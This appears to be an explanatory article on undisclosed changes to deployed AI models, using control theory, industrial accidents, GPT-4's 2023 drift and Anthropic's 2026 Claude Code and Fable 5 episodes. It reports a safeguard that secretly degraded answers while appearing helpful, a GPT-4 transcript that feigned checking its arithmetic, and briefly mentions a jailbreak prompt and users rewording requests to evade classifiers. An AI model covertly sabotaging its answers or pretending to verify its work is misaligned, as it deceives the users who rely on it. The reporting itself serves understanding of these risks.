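# Silent updates to AI models and the outdated beliefs they leave in users and operators

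## What goes wrong when an AI system changes and its users do not know?

A silent update is a change that materially alters the behaviour of an AI system already in use and that the vendor does not disclose to the people who rely on it. The vendor is the company that trains or serves the model. The people who rely on it include operators, organisations that build a product or work process on the model, and users, who work or talk with the system directly. Most commercial models run on machines that customers do not control and reach over the internet, so a vendor can change a model for all its customers at once without their installing or approving anything. Researchers measured shifts in the behaviour of OpenAI's GPT-4 during 2023, and in 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users.

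Vendors change their models for ordinary reasons. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI systems in companies, lists safety tuning, alignment adjustments (changes meant to make a model behave more as its makers want) and performance improvements, and adds that vendors do not always publish a changelog. Many such changes improve the model by most measures, but they can still do harm because people who have used a system for months know where it tends to go wrong and have arranged their work around that knowledge.

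### A firm that checks the wrong things

An imaginary firm uses a vendor's language model to summarise supplier contracts. Each summary gives the prices and the last date on which the client may cancel. After six months, the firm's reviewers have learned to expect about 60 wrong prices and 5 wrong dates in every 1,000 contracts. They don't have time to check everything, so they check all of the prices and none of the dates. If they catch every wrong price, about 5 errors per 1,000 contracts reach clients.

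The vendor then puts a newer model behind the same name. It gets only 10 prices in a thousand wrong. But when a contract has been amended, it sometimes takes the cancellation date from the original text, so 30 dates in a thousand are wrong. Total errors have fallen from 65 to 40, but the number that reach clients has risen from 5 to 30 because the reviewers still check every price and accept every date unchecked.

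*AI Assurance* gives a similar example, also hypothetical. For months, a travel assistant follows its instruction to recommend non-stop flights first. After a quiet update, it sometimes ignores the instruction. The software reports no error, satisfaction scores start to dip, and the problem continues for weeks before anyone identifies the pattern.

### The control loop and the belief inside it

Accident research had a precise account of this kind of problem before language models existed. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, calls her version STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) treats accidents as failures of control, in which the people, machines and organisations responsible for keeping a process within safe limits fail to do so. Older methods mostly look for the part that broke.

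Leveson's basic unit is a loop in which a controller issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about it. The controller may be a person, a program or an organization's management. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is a set of beliefs about the state of the process, how its variables relate to each other and how it can change. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the present and desired temperatures, while the model needed to control air traffic is enormous. Leveson (2026) notes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that a human controller's process model is usually called a mental model.

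If the controller's model of the process no longer matches the process, the controller can give an unsafe command, omit a necessary one, act too early or too late, or stop an action too soon or continue it too long.

In the contract firm, the reviewers are the controller and the production of summaries is the controlled process. Their control actions are to check, correct or pass a summary. Their process model includes the belief, built from months of corrections, that prices need checking and dates do not. That belief is true at first, but the reviewers still hold it after the vendor changes the AI model. When a summary arrives with a wrong cancellation date, the reviewer therefore passes it without checking the date. In Leveson's terms, the reviewer has omitted a necessary control action. The client misses the deadline and pays for another year.

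The model runs as the vendor built it, and the reviewers follow their checklist exactly. Because no component has failed, an investigator looking for a broken part might well blame a reviewer instead.

Acting on an outdated belief can also introduce new errors. Suppose the old model wrote dates in American order and the firm added a script to swap the day and month. If the new model writes dates in European order, the script now switches correct dates back to American order.

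Feedback should correct the outdated belief, and sometimes it does. But Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel, and the firm checks only prices. Corrections to prices drop from 60 per thousand to 10, which looks like good news. The firm learns about errors in dates only months later, from angry clients.

The reviewers' knowledge of contract law does not help much either. Leveson points out that a person who supervises automation has to maintain one mental model of the task and another of the automation. A reviewer can know everything about cancellation clauses and still be wrong about which ones the AI misreads. After a silent update, the reviewer still understands the task but has a false picture of the automation, and uses that picture to decide where to look. Leveson reports a similar problem among some Airbus A320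 pilots, who no longer scan their instruments in a fixed pattern. They direct their attention according to what they expect the automation to do, and may neglect for a long time a reading that they do not expect to change.

STAMP explains how such a loss can happen but gives no estimate of how often. Leveson built the theory for plants, aircraft and spacecraft, so applying it to office work with a language model extends it. The theory also makes no assumption about how accurate the original belief was. An operator who never knew where the old model failed has less to lose from a silent update than one who knew its failures well.

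### Industrial precedents

The closest industrial parallel is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a stop to replace the catalyst, and they warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene. Everyone, including the designers, believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst, as tests had once shown. But the catalyst's composition had changed over the years, and nobody had tested it again. The two reacted and gas built up. The operators thought the pressure swings were normal and the start-up was too slow, so they added heat until a reactor burst. Leveson stresses that the protective devices worked as designed, including one that trapped the gas by shutting the discharge line. The outdated belief was one of several causes. The reactors also had too few temperature sensors, and the operators had not been trained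 to start up the plant.

Leveson uses a borrowed term, "asynchronous evolution", for cases where one part of a system changes and the parts that depend on it do not. In one of her examples, ground controllers lost contact in 1998 with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the sun, partly because nobody had told the operators about a functional change in a procedure for spinning down its gyroscopes. Another example applies to vendors who present a new model as a straight replacement. A nuclear power plant replaced an analogue alarm display with a digital one and skipped the safety analysis, reasoning that the exchange was "like for like". The two displays may have been equivalent in normal operation, but they failed differently. The old display's screens went blank, so the operators knew at once, whereas the new display's screens froze and looked much as they had before the failure.

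The best-known example from aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software included a new function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Fortune (2020) reported that Boeing meant it to make the MAX feel exactly like previous 737s. In 2016, within hours of getting approval for a redesign of MCAS, Boeing obtained permission from the US regulator, the FAA, to remove references to it from the flight crew manual, according to a passage of the congressional inquiry quoted by the aviation site AirInsight. Pilots trained on the older aircraft therefore had an incomplete mental model of the MAX. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had assumed pilots would treat an unexpected activation as a familiar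 fault of the tail trim and react within four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The case is an imperfect example of a silent update, because a faulty sensor set off MCAS in both crashes and the pilots at least knew that they were flying a new type of aircraft. But the day before the first crash, the same aircraft had suffered the same fault and landed safely, because a third pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use.

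### What counts as a silent update

The term "silent update" is recent in this sense. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines it as a change that materially affects "user-facing behavior without corresponding public disclosure". A change is not silent if it comes with public documentation, a new version number or a new evaluation. The paper's scorecard of vendors' disclosure practices applies a stricter test, under which the disclosure must tie the change to a specific named version and an effective date. An update announced in a post saying that "the model is now more helpful" would still be silent by that test.

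Both versions concern the public record, which makes sense for a study of what outsiders can verify. For the reviewer in the contract firm, what matters is whether the information reaches the person who acts on the old belief. The FAA knew of MCAS and had approved its removal from the manual, but that did not inform the crews. Conversely, a vendor that writes privately to every affected operator and publishes nothing has informed its customers, though not the public.

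The word "materially" is harder to define. Abraham and Bucknall observe that existing rules refer to "material" or "substantial" change but rarely set a threshold. An average score alone cannot show whether a change is material. The contract firm's new model made fewer errors than the old one, but the change was still material because the errors were now in a place where nobody was checking.

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a name, such as gpt-5, that the vendor can point to a different snapshot. An operator who requests a snapshot by its own identifier is pinning the version. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the vendor or operator places before the user's text. Routing is the automatic choice of which model or configuration answers a request. A change to the system prompt or routing can alter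 what users see without changing the trained model, and Abraham and Bucknall count such a change as a silent update if nobody discloses it.

### Four cases of notice

How much people are told, and whether it helps, varies a good deal, and four cases need different remedies.

With no notice, the reviewers have only the outputs to go by, and they see those through the checks they already make.

When notice is vague, the vendor announces an improvement without saying what changed, so the reviewers can doubt their belief but cannot correct it. It would be sensible for them to check a sample of everything, including dates, for a few weeks, but that takes time. If vague announcements come every fortnight and most turn out not to affect the firm, people will probably stop responding to them. Leveson describes operators reacting the same way to alarms, ignoring them after enough false ones.

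Even full notice can fail to reach users or correct them, and more disclosure by the vendor would not fix this. A vendor might publish a dated entry describing the weakness with amended contracts, but send it to the developer who opened the account two years ago instead of the reviewers. Or the reviewers might read it and keep approving dates out of habit. Before the Moerdijk explosion, the changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion. Leveson asks whether the plant's designers never looked for that information or thought that it did not apply to them.

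In the remaining case, users suspect a change that never happened. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, so the same snapshot can answer a question well on Monday and badly on Tuesday. A reviewer who finds two wrong dates in a row may wrongly conclude that the vendor has swapped the model, and start checking dates instead of prices. Wrong prices then reach clients. User complaints, however many, therefore do not establish that a model has changed.

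### When the world changes instead

A belief about a model can also go out of date because the world has changed, even if the model has not. Leveson gives two examples from other machines. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the inertial reference software from Ariane 4 but flew a different trajectory, and it was lost shortly after launch. Designers of pacemakers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began implanting pacemakers in children. For the contract firm, the equivalent would be a new law that lengthens notice periods. The model would keep calculating dates by the old rule, and the belief that "the dates are reliable" would become false even though the vendor had changed nothing.

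People often use "drift" both for a vendor's silent updates, which *AI Assurance* calls "model drift", and for changes in the world that make an unchanged model's answers wrong. A firm can tell the two apart by keeping a hundred old contracts and running them again, repeating each one often enough to average out chance. A changed service will give a different pattern of answers, while an unchanged one will give the old pattern, with some answers now wrong. Nobody may have noticed how a new law affects an old model, but a vendor that replaces a snapshot knows that it has done so, and on what day.

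## What can change behind the same model name?

Replacing a snapshot is the most obvious way to change a model that people already use, but a vendor can also change the answers without replacing the snapshot. Strictly speaking, a model name refers to a set of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. The answer a user sees also depends on the standing instructions placed before the question, the filters that inspect the question, how long the model reasons, how much of the earlier conversation it receives, and the hardware it runs on.

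Abraham and Bucknall sort such changes into three layers. The model layer is the weights, the system layer is what the vendor builds around them, and the surface layer covers differences between products, such as a chatbot and an API (application programming interface, which an operator's software uses to send requests to the model). They observe that current rules mostly concern the weights, although many changes happen elsewhere.

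### The weights

A vendor can train a model further to make it write better code or refuse more dangerous requests. The same weights serve every kind of request, so training aimed at one kind can change how the model handles others. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) in one domain affected answers in others. Training a model to follow safety rules more closely could, for example, also change how it reads dates in a contract. The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025 came from further training. If the vendor puts the new weights behind an alias, the user sees the same name as before.

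Quantization also changes the weights, but without any training. The vendor stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and makes the model run faster. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the conversion rounds the weights, which slightly shifts the probability of each possible next word. The most likely word usually stays the same, but if two words had nearly equal probabilities, their order can flip. One different word early in a long answer can then change the rest of it.

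Users can rarely see the precision at which a model is served. Together AI, which runs other developers' models, discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format. Groq serves the same weights but does not disclose the precision. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI was the only one of seven such hosts to publish this setting. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that some vendors might quietly quantize models to cut costs, or switch to lighter models at busy times, but they document no case of either.

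### The system around the weights

The system prompt is the easiest part to change because it is only text. A vendor can edit one line and change the model's answers within hours, and users usually don't see that line.

Safety classifiers are separate programs that check requests for dangerous topics and can block a request or pass it to another model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, both from June 2026, have the same weights, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra classifiers that pass certain requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published with the two models, reports that Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The classifiers stepped in on 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair problems, the two scored 80.3% and 80%. A programmer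 fixing ordinary bugs would hardly notice the classifiers, but one whose work looks like hacking would often be using Opus 4.8 instead.

Routing can do the same thing for reasons other than safety, such as saving money. No vendor that Abraham and Bucknall studied disclosed in its API responses which route a request had taken. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays Reddit complaints that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sends parts of a job to the cheaper Haiku model more often than people expect. According to these complaints, only detailed logs show when this happens.

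Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. More reasoning generally gives better answers, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. Anyone who doesn't know that the default has been lowered will find the model quicker and a bit less careful.

A less obvious change is in how much of the conversation the model receives. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the software around it resends the conversation at each turn. Processing a long conversation repeatedly is expensive, so vendors cache it, storing the processed text for a while and reusing it. Caching alone should not affect the answers. But if the software also trims the conversation to save money, the model cannot use the missing parts, even though the user still sees the whole exchange on the screen.

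The software that runs the model on the vendor's chips also affects its output. Even an unchanged model gives slightly different probabilities for the same request, as Chauvin and colleagues saw when they repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks. This happens partly because the machines process many customers' requests together. Such small variations are normal, but a faulty server can affect the output much more seriously.

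### The same name in a chatbot and an API

An operator who tries a model in the vendor's chatbot may learn little about what the API will return. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of seven vendors offering both a chatbot and an API, none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was running. The same GPT-5 model can also behave differently on Microsoft's Azure than on OpenAI's own API, because Azure by default applies a content filter that OpenAI's API does not have.

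These differences can affect safety. Before releasing Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic found that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. It largely addressed this by changing the system prompt of its chatbot, claude.ai, and planned to fix the training later. API requests don't include that prompt, so an operator building a counselling service would have to write its own instructions. Testing the chatbot would give the operator false reassurance about how the model responds through the API.

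An update can also reach different platforms at different times. Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology classifier on its own services on 6 August 2026, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. Until they did, a biologist's request could be blocked on one platform and answered on another.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

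Claude Code is a tool that lets Claude read and edit files and run commands in a programmer's project. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. On 23 April, it reported in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had found three causes, all in the system around the model's weights, and that the API was unaffected.

| Change | In force | Models affected | What users could notice |
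|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster but less thorough work |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness and repetition after an idle hour |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Poorer code |

Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long at the high setting that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. When users complained, Anthropic added a startup notice and an effort selector, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic then restored the higher default and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff".

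Claude Code normally sends Claude's earlier reasoning back with each turn, so that the model has a record of why it made its edits. After an hour without activity, the cached conversation expires and the next request has to process everything again. Anthropic meant to drop the old reasoning once, at that point, to make the request cheaper. The bug made Claude Code keep dropping it on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude therefore kept working without the record of why it had chosen its approach. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning for the current step was lost.

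Each deletion also changed the text of the conversation, so the cache no longer matched and the next request cost more. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out early, which few users would have connected to the deletions.

Under the length limits, Claude was to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added them because its new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with the limits in place. Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give results for the others, so the 3% is not an estimate of how much worse Claude Code became overall. Few programmers could have detected a loss of that size in four days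 of ordinary work.

Together, the complaints looked like one vague decline because the changes reached different people at different times. Someone who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague who kept the defaults and resumed the previous day's session every morning would have had worse results from 4 March, much worse ones from 26 March, and a recovery by 10 April. Both would report that Claude had got worse, but their examples would not match. Only the effort change and the caching bug overlapped. Between 10 and 16 April none of the three changes was in force, so complaints about that week need another explanation.

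### Why Anthropic's tests missed the damage

Anthropic wrote that the reports were at first hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and that neither its staff's use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The reasons differed between changes. Tests of the effort setting did show a small loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Several weeks of testing the length limits found no regression because the set of evaluations was too narrow.

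The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and daily use by employees. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and many staff used a different build from the public one. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

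Anthropic called the idle session a "corner case", but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. He had 11 of them open when he read Anthropic's explanation and had recently closed dozens more. Like the reviewers in the contract firm, Anthropic's engineers relied on checks that did not cover where the errors were.

The company has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, to release risky changes gradually and to have more employees use the public build. The technology executive Rajesh Jethwa pointed out to LeadDev that the company's explanation came about seven weeks after the first change. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their complaints.

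### Were the three changes silent?

Claude Code notified users of the lower effort default, but at least one user missed the notice. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, wrote that a dialog had told users about the change and let them opt out, and that the program displayed the effort level the first few times they opened it. One user replied that they had not known about the change until the quality of the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day's work. A dialog is also little use when Claude Code runs inside an automated process that nobody is watching.

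The caching bug was silent under Abraham and Bucknall's definition because it materially changed the tool's behaviour and Anthropic published no explanation until 13 days after the repair. The definition concerns what the public can find out, so it applies even though nobody at Anthropic intended the bug or knew of it at first. Anthropic's initial lack of knowledge does matter for remedies, since vendors required to announce their changes cannot announce one they have not noticed.

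Whether the instruction setting length limits was a silent change depends on the model. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the instruction, so its users had no earlier behaviour to compare and may have taken the instruction's effect for a trait of the new model. People who stayed with Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got the same instruction under an unchanged model name. For them, the change was silent if a 3% drop on one evaluation counts as material. InfoQ quotes a commenter who thought Anthropic should at least tell users when the system prompt has changed.

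### What one developer's logs recorded

On 2 April, before Anthropic had explained anything, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's public GitHub page. Its title was "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The complaint drew on 6,852 session files, 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which a developer published under the name benvanik (2026), includes the same three totals and gives the details. Claude wrote that report from the developer's logs.

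The main finding was that Claude had stopped reading code before changing it.

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The dates do not support InfoQ's judgement that these symptoms align closely with Anthropic's three causes, at least for the largest part of the decline. Reads per edit had fallen by more than half before the effort default changed on 4 March. The data end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the caching bug and none of the period with the length limits. A likelier candidate is "adaptive thinking", which is not among Anthropic's three published causes. It lets the model adjust how long it reasons, and it became the default for Opus 4.6 on 9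 February. Cherny named it and the lower effort default as two changes that could have reduced the amount of reasoning. He later examined transcripts from a different user, whose sessions had all run at high effort. He reported that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as an API version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct.

In the report, the developer instead blamed a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from view. No reasoning blocks were hidden on 4 March, but all of them were by 12 March. Cherny replied that the setting affected only the display, and that a model analysing the logs might have missed that Claude was still reasoning. His reply addresses the hidden blocks, but the developer had also estimated that reasoning fell by about two thirds in February, when the text was still visible. For later periods, the developer inferred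 the length of the reasoning from a signature attached to each block. In the 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and visible text, the signature closely tracked the length of the text (a correlation of 0.971).

Hiding the reasoning also reduced what users could know. One person told Cherny in a reply that they read the reasoning as Claude worked and stopped the program when it was heading the wrong way. Displayed reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reaches its answer, but this user used it as feedback, and the setting removed it without changing the answers.

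The logs have other weaknesses. Most of January's were lost, which left a short baseline, and reads per edit had already dropped during it, from 21.8 in the first, partial week to 6.3 in the next. In early March the developer went from running at most three sessions at once to running between five and ten or more, across ten projects, so the later work differed from the earlier work. A script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the developer had compiled its list of phrases from the bad sessions. The figures are good evidence that Claude behaved differently for this user, but much weaker evidence of why.

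### Faulty servers, altered prompts and rerouted conversations

Anthropic had been through a similar episode in August and September 2025, when three faults in its serving systems degraded Claude's answers. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. The error affected under 1% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when Anthropic changed how it balanced traffic. Two days later, in the worst hour, it affected 16%. Users sent to the wrong server tended to stay on it, so some people had a run of bad answers while others had none.

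The other two faults, both dating from 25 August, affected the step in which the server picks the next word. One occasionally gave a high probability to words that made no sense in context, so English speakers found Thai or Chinese characters in their answers. The other was a compiler error that could make the server overlook the most probable word. The model's weights did not change throughout. Anthropic said in its account that September that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users could see a stray Chinese character, but they could only compare impressions of whether word choices had become slightly worse.

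Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, ran on altered system prompts three times in 2025, twice because of deliberate edits and once by accident. Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the other. In February, a new line told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May, an edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI then began to publish Grok's system prompts, but in July an update brought old instructions back into use, and Grok posted antisemitic messages for about 16 hours. People noticed the May and July changes quickly because the results were so grotesque. An edit that made Grok slightly favor one company's products might have lasted much longer.

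On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month, people who had selected GPT-4o found that the replies changed in the middle of a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Although the policy was public, users still had to suspect a switch to find out about it, and a person in distress is not very likely to ask which model is answering.

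### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its system card described a safeguard that affected users were not supposed to notice (passage reproduced the next day in Willison, 2026). It applied to requests for help developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or systems that train a model across many machines. The biology and cybersecurity classifiers openly passed requests to another model, whereas this safeguard kept the user on Fable 5 but made it less effective. Anthropic said it could do this by modifying the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which changes behaviour by training a small number of weights. A single request could thus get an altered model under the same name. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard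 would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Anthropic had published all this in advance for a named model, so it was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. Nothing had changed since launch, either. But a user who received a degraded answer had no way to recognise it. According to the longer extract quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected Claude to go on responding helpfully in other respects, so the tone would give no warning. An engineer who got poor advice about chip design might conclude that Fable 5 was bad at chip design, or trust the advice and build on it. Engineers whose requests were never touched could also mistake an ordinary error for sabotage.

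The policy drew immediate objections. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called it "appalling", and that Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, called it "shockingly hostile". Willison disliked the idea of a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research that might conflict with its maker's goals. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. That may justify refusing the work, but it does not by itself explain why the model had to appear to help instead of refusing openly.

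Anthropic explained the secrecy when it backed down, in a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on 11 June. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be narrower, which let Anthropic release the model sooner with very few false alarms. The argument has some force, since a notice that helps honest users also helps evaders work out what to try next. But it depends on evaders not noticing that their answers are bad, and they can test the answers like anyone else. Anthropic concluded that it had made the wrong tradeoff and apologised.

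Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, as with biology and cybersecurity requests. Anthropic revised the system card the same day, listed the change at the front and removed the traffic estimate. The revised card also discloses that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard had caused repeated reasoning failures.

Anthropic's apps now show a notice when the model has switched and a label showing which model answered. Users may still not know why it switched. Anthropic says the classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the user's message, so something the user never typed can trigger them. By default, the API blocks the request and returns a reason instead of switching models. The reply still has the HTTP status code 200, which means success, so an operator's program has to check the reason in the reply. A program that checks only for error codes will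 treat the blocked request as completed.

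## How much did GPT-4 change between March and June 2023?

Between March and June 2023, GPT-4 became much worse at some tasks and much better at others, and several of the largest changes came from how it presented its answers. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, three computer scientists at Stanford and Berkeley, measured these changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). They put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of GPT-3.5, the older model that also powered ChatGPT.

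In their first preprint, dated 18 July 2023, Chen and colleagues reported asking GPT-4 whether each of a series of prime numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. The result spread widely. Fortune covered it the next day in an article by Confino (2023), whose headline rounded the figures to 98% and 2%. Critics soon pointed out that the test could not show a loss of mathematical skill, and Chen and colleagues revised and extended the paper.

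### The tasks and the results

The revised paper covers seven kinds of task, with two problems under mathematics. Chen and colleagues sent every question through OpenAI's API with the default system prompt and a temperature of 0.1, a low setting that makes the model's word choices less random. They chose a measure for each task, such as the share of correct answers or the share of questions that the model answered at all. They also recorded response length and how often the two versions gave different final answers to the same question.

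| Task | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (first preprint, primes only) | Correct | 97.6% | 2.4% | Rose |
| Is this number prime? (500 primes, 500 composites) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy numbers" (500 questions) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
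| Opinion survey (1,506 questions) | Answered | 97.6% | 22.1% | Up about 2 points |
| Questions needing several Wikipedia look-ups | Exact match | 1.2% | 37.8% | Down almost 9 points |
| Short programming problems (50) | Accepted as sent | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct | 86.6% | 82.4% | Down 0.8 points |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | About 25% | 27.4% | Up about 2 points |

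GPT-4 improved on the look-up questions and slightly on the puzzles. It also answered fewer sensitive questions, which was an improvement because the models were not supposed to answer them. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak prompt that tells the model to play an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of these questions in March and 31% in June. GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both months.

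Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues checked this for the opinion survey. When they asked GPT-3.5 every question twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers differed between the two runs. Between the March and June versions, 27% of answers differed.

An average score can also hide changes in individual answers. GPT-4's medical score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues interpret this as GPT-4 correcting old mistakes and making new ones.

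### Why 97.6% became 84%

The preprint's test set contained only primes. On such a set, a program that always prints "prime" scores 100% and one that always prints "composite" scores 0%, although neither can distinguish primes from composites. If the set also included an equal number of composites, both programs would score 50%.

The June version of GPT-4 behaved very much like the second program. In the revised test of 1,000 numbers, it called almost everything composite, so it labelled 499 of the 500 composites correctly but recognised only 12 of the 500 primes, the same 2.4% that the preprint reported. Its overall score was 511 correct answers, or 51.1%.

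The March version was less like the first program than the preprint's figure suggests. If it again got 488 of the 500 primes right (97.6%), the other 352 of its 840 correct answers were for the 500 composites. It could therefore recognise some composites, but these totals don't show which ones.

Soon after the preprint appeared, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) ran a harder test, described in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They took 500 products of two primes and excluded any with a factor below 30, so that checking the last digit would not help. The March version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them prime, and the June version called nearly all of them composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that only their default guess had changed.

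Their result is consistent with the revised 84% because many composites are easy to identify. About two thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 end in an even digit or a 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and every other number prime would score about 84% on the revised test. GPT-4 could have reached its score this way, though that does not prove it did. Chen and colleagues report that the March version correctly identified numbers divisible by 2 or 5. It also wrongly stated that 4,323 is not divisible by 3.

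In one March transcript, the model listed every prime up to 139 and stated that none divides 19,997, without doing any of the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a pretence of checking. Chen and colleagues reply, in effect, with a second transcript in which the model does the divisions for the same number.

### The missing steps

A larger part of the mathematical decline came from the model no longer showing its work. The prompt told it to think step by step, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting that generally helped models of that period with multi-step problems. When asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4 wrote 638 characters on average in March but only about four in June, enough for "No". Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this change.

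Chen and colleagues also asked the same questions without requesting any steps, which allows a comparison:

| GPT-4's accuracy | March, no steps requested | March, steps requested | June, no steps requested | June, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Counting happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |

A happy number is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. Thirteen is happy, because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The model had to count the happy numbers in a short interval, which is tedious but easy if it writes out each step.

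This second problem is better evidence than the primes because the answer is a count, so a model can't score highly by always giving the same word. The June version did slightly better than the March version when the prompt didn't ask for step-by-step reasoning. When the prompt did ask for it, the March version wrote about 2,160 characters and usually got the count right, while the June version wrote about 10 characters and usually got it wrong. A user who kept using that prompt after it had worked in March would have seen accuracy fall by more than half.

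### Changed behaviour and lost capability

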